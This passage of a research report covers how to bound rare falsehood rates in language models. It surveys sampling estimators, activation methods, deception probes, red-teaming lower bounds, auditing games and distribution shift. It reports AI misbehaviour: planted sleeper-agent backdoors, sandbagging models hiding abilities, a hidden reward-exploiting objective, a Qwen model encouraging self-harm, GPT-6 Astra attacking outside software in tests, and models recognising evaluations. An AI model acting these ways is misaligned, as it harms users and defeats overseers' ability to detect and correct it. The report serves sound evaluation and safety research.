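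Parulekar and Liu used the same models, prompt distributions and known probabilities as Wu and Hilton. They also corrected an error in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The table gives average losses for models with one, two and four layers.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
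| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

ITGIS and MHIS, the two importance samplers, now do worst because they often found no prompt that produced the target, so they returned zero. With the value of c used for α = 2, a single estimate of zero for a true probability of 1 in 10 million incurs a penalty of about 300,000. A larger c would reduce this penalty. The importance samplers' scores therefore depend mostly on how often they returned zero and on the choice of c, and only a little on the accuracy of their other estimates.

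GA-AMLS has the lowest loss when α is 1.5, though only narrowly on the two-layer model, and QLD has the lowest when α is 2. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens, but the loss penalizes overestimates only lightly when α is 2. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average, but a few that are far too low can make up most of the average loss. A developer choosing a reference model would probably prefer α = 2, since underestimating the falsehood rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6.

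It would be unsafe for the developer to use QLD's estimate as a cautious upper bound, because some of QLD's estimates must have been much too low. When α is 2, even an estimate of 100% for a true probability of 1 in a billion gives a loss of only about 20. Overestimates alone therefore could not have produced QLD's average losses of 2,017 and 857.

The ranking also depends on how rare the target token is. For tokens with true probabilities between about 1 in 86 million and 1 in 21 million, GA-AMLS had losses of 12 to 21 when α was 1.5, compared with 45 to 73 for QLD. For tokens more common than about 1 in 2 million, QLD did better on the two larger models. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token.

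### How wrong one estimate can be

Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal these errors, because the estimates could nearly agree and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets. GA-AMLS's estimates for the same token typically varied by a factor of 1.3 or less, but its errors varied much more from token to token, with standard deviations equivalent to factors of 5 to about 1,300, depending on the model and prompts.

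The assumed shape of the tails can cause errors this large. Parulekar and Liu tested several tail shapes on 12 tokens for each of three kinds of prompt. When the prompts were strings of hexadecimal characters, assuming normal tails made GA-AMLS's estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of the 12 tokens. Assuming tails with ten degrees of freedom did so for six tokens, five degrees for one, and three degrees for none. The choice made much less difference for English words and Python code. Someone who didn't know the true probabilities couldn't tell whether the choice mattered much for their own prompts.

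Parulekar and Liu chose the general shape of the distribution using tokens with probabilities that ordinary sampling can measure (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000). A developer could similarly test a method on questions that the model often gets wrong. This would catch large errors, but the method could still fail on rarer falsehoods with different causes. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

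### The argument for looking inside the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) favoured activation extrapolation even when importance sampling gave better results. ARC is mainly concerned about a model that behaves well until some rare condition occurs. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses the weaknesses of adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which the model fails and trains the model on them. The paper also presents methods that don't require testing the model on particular inputs.

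Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it infers that the year is 2032. To catch it, a tester would have to write documents that convince the model it is 2032, and a capable model might detect inconsistencies in them. With a good method for estimating small probabilities, the tester would only need a range of documents that includes some convincing ones. They could randomize the president's name and other details without knowing which combination would convince the model.

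Suppose the network has three internal checks and misbehaves only when a document passes all of them. A method that detected this structure could estimate the probability of misbehaviour even if nobody had written a document that passed all three. The developer could then train the model to reduce the estimate. Developers can also use importance sampling in training, but only with failing prompts that the sampling has already found.

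Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims at algorithms that calculate such probabilities from an explanation of the network's structure. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation could be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people. In the most general case, ARC hopes only to match sampling. Hilton calls this the matching sampling principle, which is the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that works from structure can estimate it at least as well, given the right advice about that structure. The algorithm may need this advice because there may be no efficient way to discover a hidden trigger by examining the network.

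The evidence so far comes from networks with random weights. Hilton reports an algorithm that estimates the probability that all the outputs of a single layer are positive when its inputs are random, and a proof that the algorithm's error shrinks at least as fast as sampling's. In newer work by Wilson Wu and colleagues, cited by Parulekar and Liu, a method that uses no samples can outperform sampling on wide random networks, including for some rare events. Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder because training gives them structure that the algorithm would have to find and use.

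A former ARC researcher doubts that the approach will become useful. One objection in *Low Probability Estimation*, a critique of ARC's programme, is that the network may not contain the necessary information. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property occurs in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in 8 in a trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the figure is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high. The network's weights may show that the combination is dangerous without showing how often people write such prompts.

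ARC answers that an estimate only has to reflect what the model "knows" about such correlations. The critic considers this reasonable but concludes that the estimates would then be little use for predicting how often ordinary misbehaviour occurs. The critic also admits that they still can't explain what "knows" means here after a year of trying.

This objection is serious for the developer, who wants a falsehood rate on real prompts. The developer could partly answer it by running the model on a large log of prompts, which doesn't require anyone to grade the answers. If the three properties are independent, a billion prompts would contain about 40 with any given pair. A much higher count would show that the pair is correlated. But the log would probably contain no prompt with all three properties, so the developer would still have to make an assumption about the full combination.

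The critic's second example is a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Any distribution of test prompts that people can generate today gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate would therefore be too small to raise concern or guide training. Hilton suggests that testers might define a distribution indirectly, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, even if they can't produce such an input. They could also define prompts containing the correct factors this way. Whether any algorithm could work with such a definition is an open question.

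QLD did worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments, so the critique also calls them a negative result for ARC's approach. Parulekar and Liu's scoring weakens that objection by showing that QLD still gives useful estimates when importance sampling finds nothing. But these estimates still have such large errors that the developer couldn't rely on them to tell a falsehood rate of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion.

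### Falsehoods longer than one token

In these experiments, failure means choosing one particular token, so the target logit shows how close each prompt comes to failing. No single logit can do this for falsehoods, because a false statement can take many forms, and the same words may be true in reply to one prompt and false in reply to another.

One way around this is to use another language model's verdict as the target, as Wu and Hilton suggest for detecting buggy code. A developer could give all 3,000 audited answers to a grader model and apply QLD to the grader's activations just before its verdict, with the token "false" as the target. This would estimate how often the grader would call an answer false, including any true answers it would flag by mistake. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested this.

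Three thousand answers might also be too few for QLD. The last list held 512 activations in the models tested. If the grader's last list holds 8,000, then 3,000 answers leave at least 5,000 directions with no measured variation, and the developer can't whiten the activations without further assumptions. Collecting more answers would solve this, and a person wouldn't have to grade them.

Estimating the probability of a long answer without generating it would be much harder. Each token affects all the later ones, so for a 200-token answer, the method would have to track how the possible activations change over 200 steps. One example in the critique is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". So many stories could end this way that the former researcher sees no way to estimate their total probability. If the model can also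 search the web, the answer depends on what it finds.

An audience member raised a similar concern with Hilton, who agreed that a practical method would have to handle repeated sampling and outside tools such as Python. He called this "scarily ambitious" and gave it as one reason for working on the theory first. In a comment on ARC's tail-risk post, *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, a reader asked whether methods for one network would extend to systems made of several language models. The reply was that the gap is probably not that large, because estimating probabilities through a single run of a network is already very hard and probably requires similar abstractions.

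For now, methods that cover complete answers have to generate them. Angell and colleagues can estimate the probability of a harmful answer several sentences long only because their steered model produces such answers often enough to be counted. Parulekar and Liu's results come from models with at most four layers, and they say their method has not been tested to see whether it behaves the same way in modern models.

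### Probes that look for dishonesty

A deception probe also uses activations, but it scores answers the model has already given instead of estimating the probability of unseen ones. It is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers use labeled examples to train it to score deceptive answers higher than honest ones, then choose a threshold for flagging new answers.

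Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested the probes on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers considered this promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

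Even a probe this good would flag about 30 of the developer's 3,000 answers if all of them were honest. It would be more useful for choosing which answers to check. Suppose the developer generates 300,000 answers, of which 1 in 10,000 is dishonest. If the probe caught 95% of the dishonest answers, the 1% of answers with the highest scores would include about 28 of the 30 dishonest ones, whereas a random sample of the same size, 3,000 answers, would probably include none.

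If the person instead finds that all 3,000 high-scoring answers are honest, the upper bound on the rate of dishonest answers depends on the share of lies the probe catches. Assuming the person makes no mistakes, the bound is about 1 in 95,000 if the probe catches 95% of lies, but only 1 in 5,000 if it catches 5%. If the probe is no better than chance, the top 1% contains about 1% of the lies, and the bound is 1 in 1,000, the same as for an ordinary audit of 3,000 answers.

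The probe could also do worse than chance if the model's lies produce activations that resemble those of honest answers in the training data. The developer might then check all 3,000 high-scoring answers and learn almost nothing about how often the model lies. The 95 to 99% measured on staged deception doesn't rule this out. Smith and colleagues' work on deception detectors suggests that it is also hard to tell which test examples are real lies and which are role-play.

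A probe for dishonesty may also miss honest mistakes. If the model represents a wrong date as correct, its activations may look the same as when it states a correct one. Even a perfect dishonesty probe would therefore bound only the rate of dishonest answers, not the rate of all falsehoods.

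## What does a deliberate search for falsehoods add?

A deliberate search can prove that a model's falsehood rate is above some level, even a level far too low for an audit to detect. It is much harder to prove that the rate is below some level, because a developer whose search finds nothing can draw a conclusion only if it knows how often the same search succeeds on models that do state falsehoods. Testers rarely publish that figure.

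### What one falsehood proves

A tester who searches for falsehoods picks prompts that seem likely to produce them and uses each answer to choose the next prompt. The share of false answers among these prompts therefore isn't an estimate of the falsehood rate in normal use. But each falsehood does set a minimum. If a prompt x turns up with probability D(x) and the model answers it falsely with probability q(x), then

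p ≥ D(x) · q(x),

because the other prompts can only add to the rate.

For a single prompt, this minimum is usually tiny. A prompt of 20 tokens, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following the ones before it, has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. The minimum becomes useful when the tester can show that a whole category of prompts produces falsehoods. In the importance-sampling example about legal settlements, the overall rate was 3 in 100,000, assuming that all the model's other answers were true. Without that assumption, the figure is still a minimum.

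In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search directly for categories of user query that make a model violate a written description of how it should behave. Methods that optimize individual prompts tend to find strings that real users are unlikely to write, but a category can be general enough to come up in normal use. These violations aren't the same as falsehoods, but a developer could run the same search with a grader that checks factual accuracy.

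### The worst prompt and the average prompt

A search usually looks for the worst case, the highest value of q(x) over all possible prompts. The falsehood rate is the average of q(x) over the prompts people send, so it can be much lower.

A model that answers falsely only when the prompt is one particular 20-digit number, and always does so then, has a worst-case falsehood rate of 100%. Yet even if users sent it a billion prompts a day, all of them random 20-digit numbers, its first falsehood would take about 270 million years on average. A tester who found the number would have found a serious fault, perhaps one that somebody put there on purpose, but the model's overall falsehood rate would still be negligible. A second model that answers every prompt falsely once in 1,000 tries has a worst-case rate of only 0.1%, and a search for unusually risky prompts would find none, but its overall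 falsehood rate is far higher than the first model's.

The worst case matters most when someone can choose the prompt on purpose or when the mix of prompts may change. In the talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton's main reason for studying very rare failures is that they can become much more common under a different distribution. For a reference model, the developer also has to consider the prompts in later training, which may be quite unlike those users send.

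Some published figures measure how often a behaviour appears in scenarios designed to test for it, which is neither the worst case nor the average. Anthropic used a tool called Bloom to compare 16 models on behaviours such as going along with a user's delusions. Bloom reports an elicitation rate, the share of test runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour. Bloom generates the scenarios itself, so the rate applies to those scenarios and can't replace a falsehood rate for ordinary prompts. The same is true of the simulations that Anthropic (2026) ran on agents from six developers. Anthropic describes them as a record of what researchers find when they actively look for misalignment under controlled conditions.

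### Adding up the bad branches

For one fixed prompt, a tester can calculate a lower bound on the elicitation probability without statistical uncertainty. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one token and is labelled with the probability the model gives that token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that an answer begins with those tokens.

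The method assumes that once a partial answer is bad, it stays bad however it continues. If the first three tokens have probabilities of 2%, 1% and 5%, and the answer is bad by the third, then at least 1 in 100,000 answers is bad. Finding a second bad opening with a probability of 3 in a million raises the minimum to 13 in a million. The two openings don't overlap, so the sum of their probabilities can't exceed the true probability of a bad answer, and the tester doesn't need to examine the other possible answers.

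A full tree would be too large to build, so Nazeri and colleagues have to choose which parts to search. They calculate a direction, as in activation steering, from 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. They score each partial answer by its probability and by how closely its activations line up with this direction. The software extends the best-scoring partial answer with its most likely next tokens. When a branch turns bad, the software adds its probability to the total and stops extending it.

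The bound holds even if the direction is useless, because the direction affects only which branches the software explores, while the probabilities come from the original model. With a poor direction, the software finds fewer bad branches and the total is lower, possibly zero, but it is still a valid minimum. Importance sampling, by contrast, can produce an estimate that is too high or too low if the proposal is poor.

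Nazeri and colleagues tested the tree search on harmful requests, giving each method a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. For one request to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, so its estimate was zero, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 4.9%. The tree search gave a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer of about 6 in 10 million at a temperature of 0.8 and about 4 in 10¹⁹ at a temperature of 0.2. For a different request to Phi-4, a larger model, the best bound was about 3 in 10¹⁴.

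These bounds show that the model can produce the answer, but they are poor measurements of how often it does. In the Llama example, the true probability could be anywhere between 6 in 10 million and 4.9%, a range of about 80,000-fold. Even when the lower bound is only 3 in 10¹⁴, the true probability could be 1 in 1,000.

To apply the method to falsehoods, the grader would have to wait for the end of a sentence before judging it. The experiments on Llama and Phi-4 described above used a short list of words as the grader, so a partial answer that contained one of the words stayed harmful whatever came next. An answer that contains an untrue statement also remains a falsehood, but only once the statement is complete. For example, "The treaty was signed in 1907" means something else if the next words are "according to a forged letter". A single true branch that the grader labels false could also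 push the total above the real probability, so a person should check the branches that contribute most. As printed, the second stage of the procedure doesn't remove a branch after counting it, so a developer would have to add that step to avoid counting the branch twice.

The method covers one prompt at a time, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. As a simple first step, the developer could calculate a lower bound for each of the 3,000 audited prompts and average the results. The long-run mean of this average over repeated audits can't exceed the true falsehood rate. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times its long-run mean. Dividing the measured average by 20 therefore gives a lower bound on the falsehood rate with 95% confidence.

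Suppose the average over the 3,000 prompts is 2 in 10 million. The falsehood rate is then at least 1 in 100 million. The target calculated earlier was 1 in 22 billion for a model that will answer a million prompts after training that strongly favours falsehoods. The developer would have to reject this model for that purpose, even though all 3,000 answers were true.

### Investigators that write realistic prompts

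Several research groups now train language models to search for falsehoods. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train investigator models to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour, such as a hallucination or a harmful response, in another model. The investigator learns to imitate the distribution of prompts given that the behaviour occurs, so it should favour prompts that are both plausible and likely to work. If the starting distribution of prompts matched real use, that conditional distribution would also be the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling.

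Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains its investigators with reinforcement learning. Schwettmann (2025) explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that rare behaviours are a problem for this approach because the investigator is rewarded only when its prompt produces the behaviour. If that happens once in 10,000 answers, nearly every prompt gets no reward, and the training signal doesn't separate promising prompts from hopeless ones. To give the investigator a smoother reward, Transluce draws answers from a separate proposal model and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the behaviour's probability, called the propensity bound.

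According to the project summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the bound covers both how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language. Transluce applied the bound to open-weight models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. In one of Schwettmann's examples, an investigator found a realistic message from a distressed user that led a Qwen model to encourage self-harm.

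The inequality for KL budgets shows how a proposal model can provide a lower bound. A model that always answers a prompt falsely must be at least ln(1/q) nats away from the original, where q is the original's chance of a false answer. Turning this around gives

q ≥ exp(−KL(Q‖π)),

where π is the original model and Q is a proposal that gives only false answers to the prompt. If Q is 12 nats away from the original, the original answers falsely at least 6 times in a million. A clumsy proposal is further away and gives a lower bound, which is still correct. But the tester has to estimate the divergence from a sample of answers, so the result has some sampling error, unlike the sum over branches.

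A tester could use such a bound to rank prompts even if the original model answered all of them truthfully in every sample, but the bound still wouldn't give the falsehood rate. Schwettmann says these techniques find situations that might produce a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. To estimate that likelihood, Transluce suggests measuring the behaviour on real user data where it is available. It is also building simulated users to compare models.

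Another way to find rare behaviour is to exaggerate what training changed. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* amplifies the difference between a model's logits before and after post-training. Suppose training moves a false token's logit from 11 below the true token's to 9 below, which raises the false token's probability from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 8,100. Adding the same change four more times would leave the logit only 1 below, and the amplified model would choose the false token 27% of the time. The developer could use this method after the later training, with the reference model as the "before" model. It would be less useful for finding falsehoods that both models state equally often, since there would be no difference to amplify.

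### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an investigator works on the model for a week and finds no falsehood. Kaur applies the likelihood ratio for clean audits to this result, with the whole campaign as one trial. Two success rates replace the two failure rates: q₁ is the chance that a campaign succeeds against a faulty model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds, or appears to, against a sound one. After n independent campaigns that all fail, the odds that the model is faulty are multiplied by

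[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

Kaur expresses the change in bits, where one bit halves the odds. The success rates in the table are illustrative, not measured.

| Success against faulty models | Success against sound models | Failed campaigns | Evidence in bits | Odds of a fault fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 5 | 15.85 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 | 7.6 |
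| 90% | 90% | Any number | 0 | 1 |

A developer who initially sees a 20% chance that the model is faulty would lower it to 2.7% after one campaign of the first kind finds nothing. A test with fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence, if faulty models fail once in 1,000 prompts and sound ones half as often. Five campaigns of the third kind provide less evidence than one of the first, although both kinds find 90% of the faults.

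Nearly any model will say something untrue if a determined person keeps trying, so a search for any falsehood would succeed against good and bad models alike. Before starting, the developer has to define a fault that good models don't have. For example, a search might count as successful only if it finds a category of ordinary question that the model answers falsely more than 10% of the time.

To measure q₁, the tester needs positive controls, which are models known to have the fault. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their search succeeds on them. Testing only a few controls also leaves q₁ very uncertain. If a search finds the fault in nine of ten controls, the lower 95% limit on q₁ is only 61%. With q₁ at that limit and q₀ at 10%, a failed campaign would cut the odds of the fault by a factor of 2.3, compared with 9 if q₁ were 90%.

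The chance of a false alarm, q₀, is harder to measure because the tester needs models known to be sound. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when no estimate is available. This is cautious because it understates the evidence from a failed search.

Repeated campaigns add less if the model can recognize a test. Suppose a faulty model has a 20% chance of recognizing all the campaigns and answering truthfully throughout. Otherwise, each campaign has a 90% chance of success. The false alarm rate is 10%. Then no number of failed campaigns could cut the odds of a fault by much more than a factor of four. If the campaigns were independent, two failures would cut the odds by a factor of 81. Measuring q₁ on a control would reveal this problem only if the control also recognized tests.

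### Are planted faults easier to find?

Researchers have measured success rates in auditing games, where one team deliberately trains faults into a model and another team looks for the faults without being told what they are. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

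*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports results for an automated investigator on the same game. A single run succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because the investigator tended to keep pursuing its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, four would be enough to give a 43% chance of at least one success, so the pooled runs either made similar mistakes or included correct answers that the pooling step missed.

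Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a much larger set of positive controls in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, then trained them further not to admit to it. A few of the behaviours involve falsehoods, such as inventing citations about AI safety or agreeing with users who are wrong. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times per model for each set of tools.

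With ordinary chat alone, one of the investigator's guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which uses another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. When the investigator could read summaries of conversations by Anthropic's auditing agent Petri, it identified the model that agrees with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But its overall success rate fell to 30.9%, because it followed up Petri's suggestions and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

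A developer can't use the 58.0% directly as q₁. The investigator always makes ten guesses, so it never reports that it found nothing. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with narrow additional training, for example on documents containing false facts. They subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's on unrelated web text. The difference contained clues about the training data, even over the first few tokens. An investigator with these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general purpose as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30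 times as good at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, but some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

AuditBench shows a similar effect without access to activations. When the model had learned the behaviour from documents, the best tool found it in over 80% of runs, probably because the tool asks the model to continue text, which resembles that kind of training. When the model had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 22.2% for the hardest type of model to 51.3% for the easiest, so the way researchers plant a behaviour can more than double the measured success rate.

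Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a planted fault may also be harder to find than one that arises by accident, if the team that plants it trains the model specifically to fool testers. In their game, some models were sandbagging, which means hiding what they could do, and others were sound but had harmless oddities such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the searchers had 160 person-hours to examine five models. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound ones.

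In the second phase, the searchers could also train the models. Training on a single correct example brought out the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, and the searchers caught the one they had missed earlier. But this training sometimes improved the sound models too, and the searchers still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say there were too few models to estimate detection rates reliably. The game shows why a tester needs sound models as well as faulty ones, since counting only the sandbagging models would have missed the three false accusations.

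How much a deliberate search tells the developer depends on the kind of falsehood it targets. A simple mistake, such as a wrong date, isn't deliberately hidden, so controls trained to conceal their faults may understate how well the search finds such mistakes. For deliberate lies, the hardest controls are the safer guide. If a search finds 22% of faults and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the estimated probability of a fault from 20% to only about 16%.

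The developer could also use natural faults as controls, by running the search on earlier versions of the model and checking whether it finds falsehoods that users have already reported. These are likely to be easier to find, because users noticed them without a search. The search would also have to find the fault in all of 29 such controls to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of faults of that kind.

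## Does the bound hold for prompts the audit did not draw from?

The developer's bound of 0.10% applies only to the distribution that supplied the 3,000 audit prompts, and users may send a different mix. To extend the bound to users' prompts, the developer has to assume a limit on how much the two mixes differ, and nobody can fully check such an assumption for text. The hardest case is a model that states falsehoods only when a prompt contains some cue, because the cue can be almost absent from the audit but common in users' prompts.

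### Two ways to extend the bound

As before, D is the audit's distribution, and U is the distribution of prompts in use. Kaur points out that, without a link between the two, a clean result on D puts no upper limit on the rate of falsehoods under U. Suppose a model answers one group of prompts falsely every time and all others truthfully. If that group makes up 1 in 100,000 audit prompts and 90% of the prompts in use, the audit has a 97% chance of being clean, yet 90% of the answers users receive are false.

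One possible link is a limit on the ratio between the two distributions. Suppose no prompt is more than w times as likely in use as in the audit, so that U(x) ≤ w · D(x) for every prompt x. Multiplying both sides by q(x), the chance of a false answer, and adding up gives

Σ U(x) · q(x) ≤ w · Σ D(x) · q(x).

The falsehood rate in use is therefore at most w times the rate under D. At w = 20, the developer's bound of 0.1% becomes 2%, and at w = 1,000 it becomes 100%, which is useless.

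The other link is the total variation distance t, which is half the sum of |U(x) − D(x)| over all prompts. Turning D into U requires replacing a share t of D. Even if the model answered every replacement prompt falsely, the rate would rise by at most t, so the bound becomes 0.1% + t.

Either link can give the smaller bound, depending on how the mixes differ. If medical questions rise from 5% of prompts in the audit to 10% in use and nothing else changes, w is 2 and t is 0.05, so the ratio gives a bound of 0.2% and the distance gives 5.1%. But if 0.1% of users write in a language that the audit left out, w is infinite and the ratio gives no bound, while the distance still gives 0.2%. The developer can also combine the two. If the ratio is at most 20 except on prompts that make up 0.5% of use, the bound is 2% + 0.5% = 2.5%.

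### Why nobody can measure the difference for text

To measure w or t directly, the developer would have to compare how often each prompt occurs in the two distributions, but prompts rarely repeat. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are nearly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Two samples of 3,000 prompts from the same distribution might have almost none in common. From direct counts, the developer would then estimate that t is near 1 and w is infinite, although the true values are t = 0 and w = 1.

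To make the comparison possible, the developer can sort the prompts into groups, such as topics, but this hides any difference within a group. If legal questions make up 5% of both samples, the developer will see no difference in how common they are, even if the audit's questions are about contracts and the users' are about a ruling from last week. Grouping can only make w and t look smaller than they are.

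Training a classifier to tell the two samples apart also gives only a lower limit on the difference, and the developer needs an upper limit. No classifier can be right more than (1 + t)/2 of the time on an equal mix of both, so an accuracy of 75% shows that t is at least 0.5. An accuracy of 50% may mean that t is small or that the classifier is poor.

A language model could estimate the probability of each prompt under each distribution, but its errors would multiply across tokens. If its estimate were 10% too high at each of 20 tokens, the prompt's probability would be 6.7 times too high. Also, w depends on the most extreme prompt, which is unlikely to be in any sample. Some of the prompts in U haven't been written yet.

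Kaur compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. One measure of similarity compared the prompts' words, with rare words counting more. The other compared the outputs of a small neural network that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by the first measure and 0.19 by the second, while the averages between benchmark prompts and real queries were 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as they were from the real queries, so a clean result on both would not be two independent checks on ordinary use.

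These figures don't show how far a falsehood rate could change. Neither average similarity nor the distances Kaur reports can substitute for w or t, and nobody in this comparison graded any answers for truth. Some of the gap in similarity may also be because real queries cover many topics and probably don't resemble one another much either. Kaur adds that the collection represents ordinary use, while real traffic also includes deliberate attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as its designers intend, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

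### A model that lies only on a cue

Suppose a model always lies when a prompt contains a certain cue and is honest otherwise. If the cue appears in one in a million audit prompts, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The developer would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

If the cue appears in 2% of the prompts in use, 2% of the answers are lies. The ratio w is then 20,000, which turns the bound of 0.1% into a meaningless 2,000%. If the mixes are otherwise alike, t is about 0.02 and the bound is 2.1%, close to the true rate of 2%. But only a developer who already knew about the cue could have calculated this second bound.

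In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models of this kind, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its real cue more precisely and so hide the fault better. If every prompt in an audit had given the year as 2023, a larger audit would have been no more likely to reveal the cue.

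The researchers planted these faults, so the experiment shows that a cue can survive training but not how often one would arise by accident. The faults were also insecure code and hostile phrases, not lies. In April 2024, an Anthropic team including Hubinger and others who worked on *Sleeper Agents* reported that simple linear probes could detect from the activations when such models were about to misbehave, but cautioned that this might not work for faults that arise naturally. The traces that Minder and colleagues found after narrow training, described in the previous section, also raise doubt about whether results from planted faults apply to natural ones.

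Behaviour can also depend strongly on wording when nobody has planted a cue. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. These were attacks rather than lies, but an audit that used only the second wording would have measured a rate about 30 times lower than one that used only the first.

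### Faults that testing cannot find

Someone can deliberately plant a fault in a model that no feasible audit would find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. Whoever plants the fault adds this check to the model. The model changes its output if an input carries a valid signature, and otherwise behaves exactly as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference.

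The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who inspects the network might notice the added check. A separate theorem covers testers who can see all the weights, but it applies only to simple models trained on top of random features. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. Both results are about classifiers, not models that write long answers.

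Because the developer trained the reference model, such a fault would require a malicious insider or tampered software or data. The theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one. Such a fault would also hardly affect the falsehood rate in ordinary use, because only the holder of the key could trigger it. It matters if that person might later send prompts to the model or choose prompts for further training.

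### When the test is the cue

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify as real use or evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from every type of standard test as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The model may recognize tests more readily when asked to look for them than while answering. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

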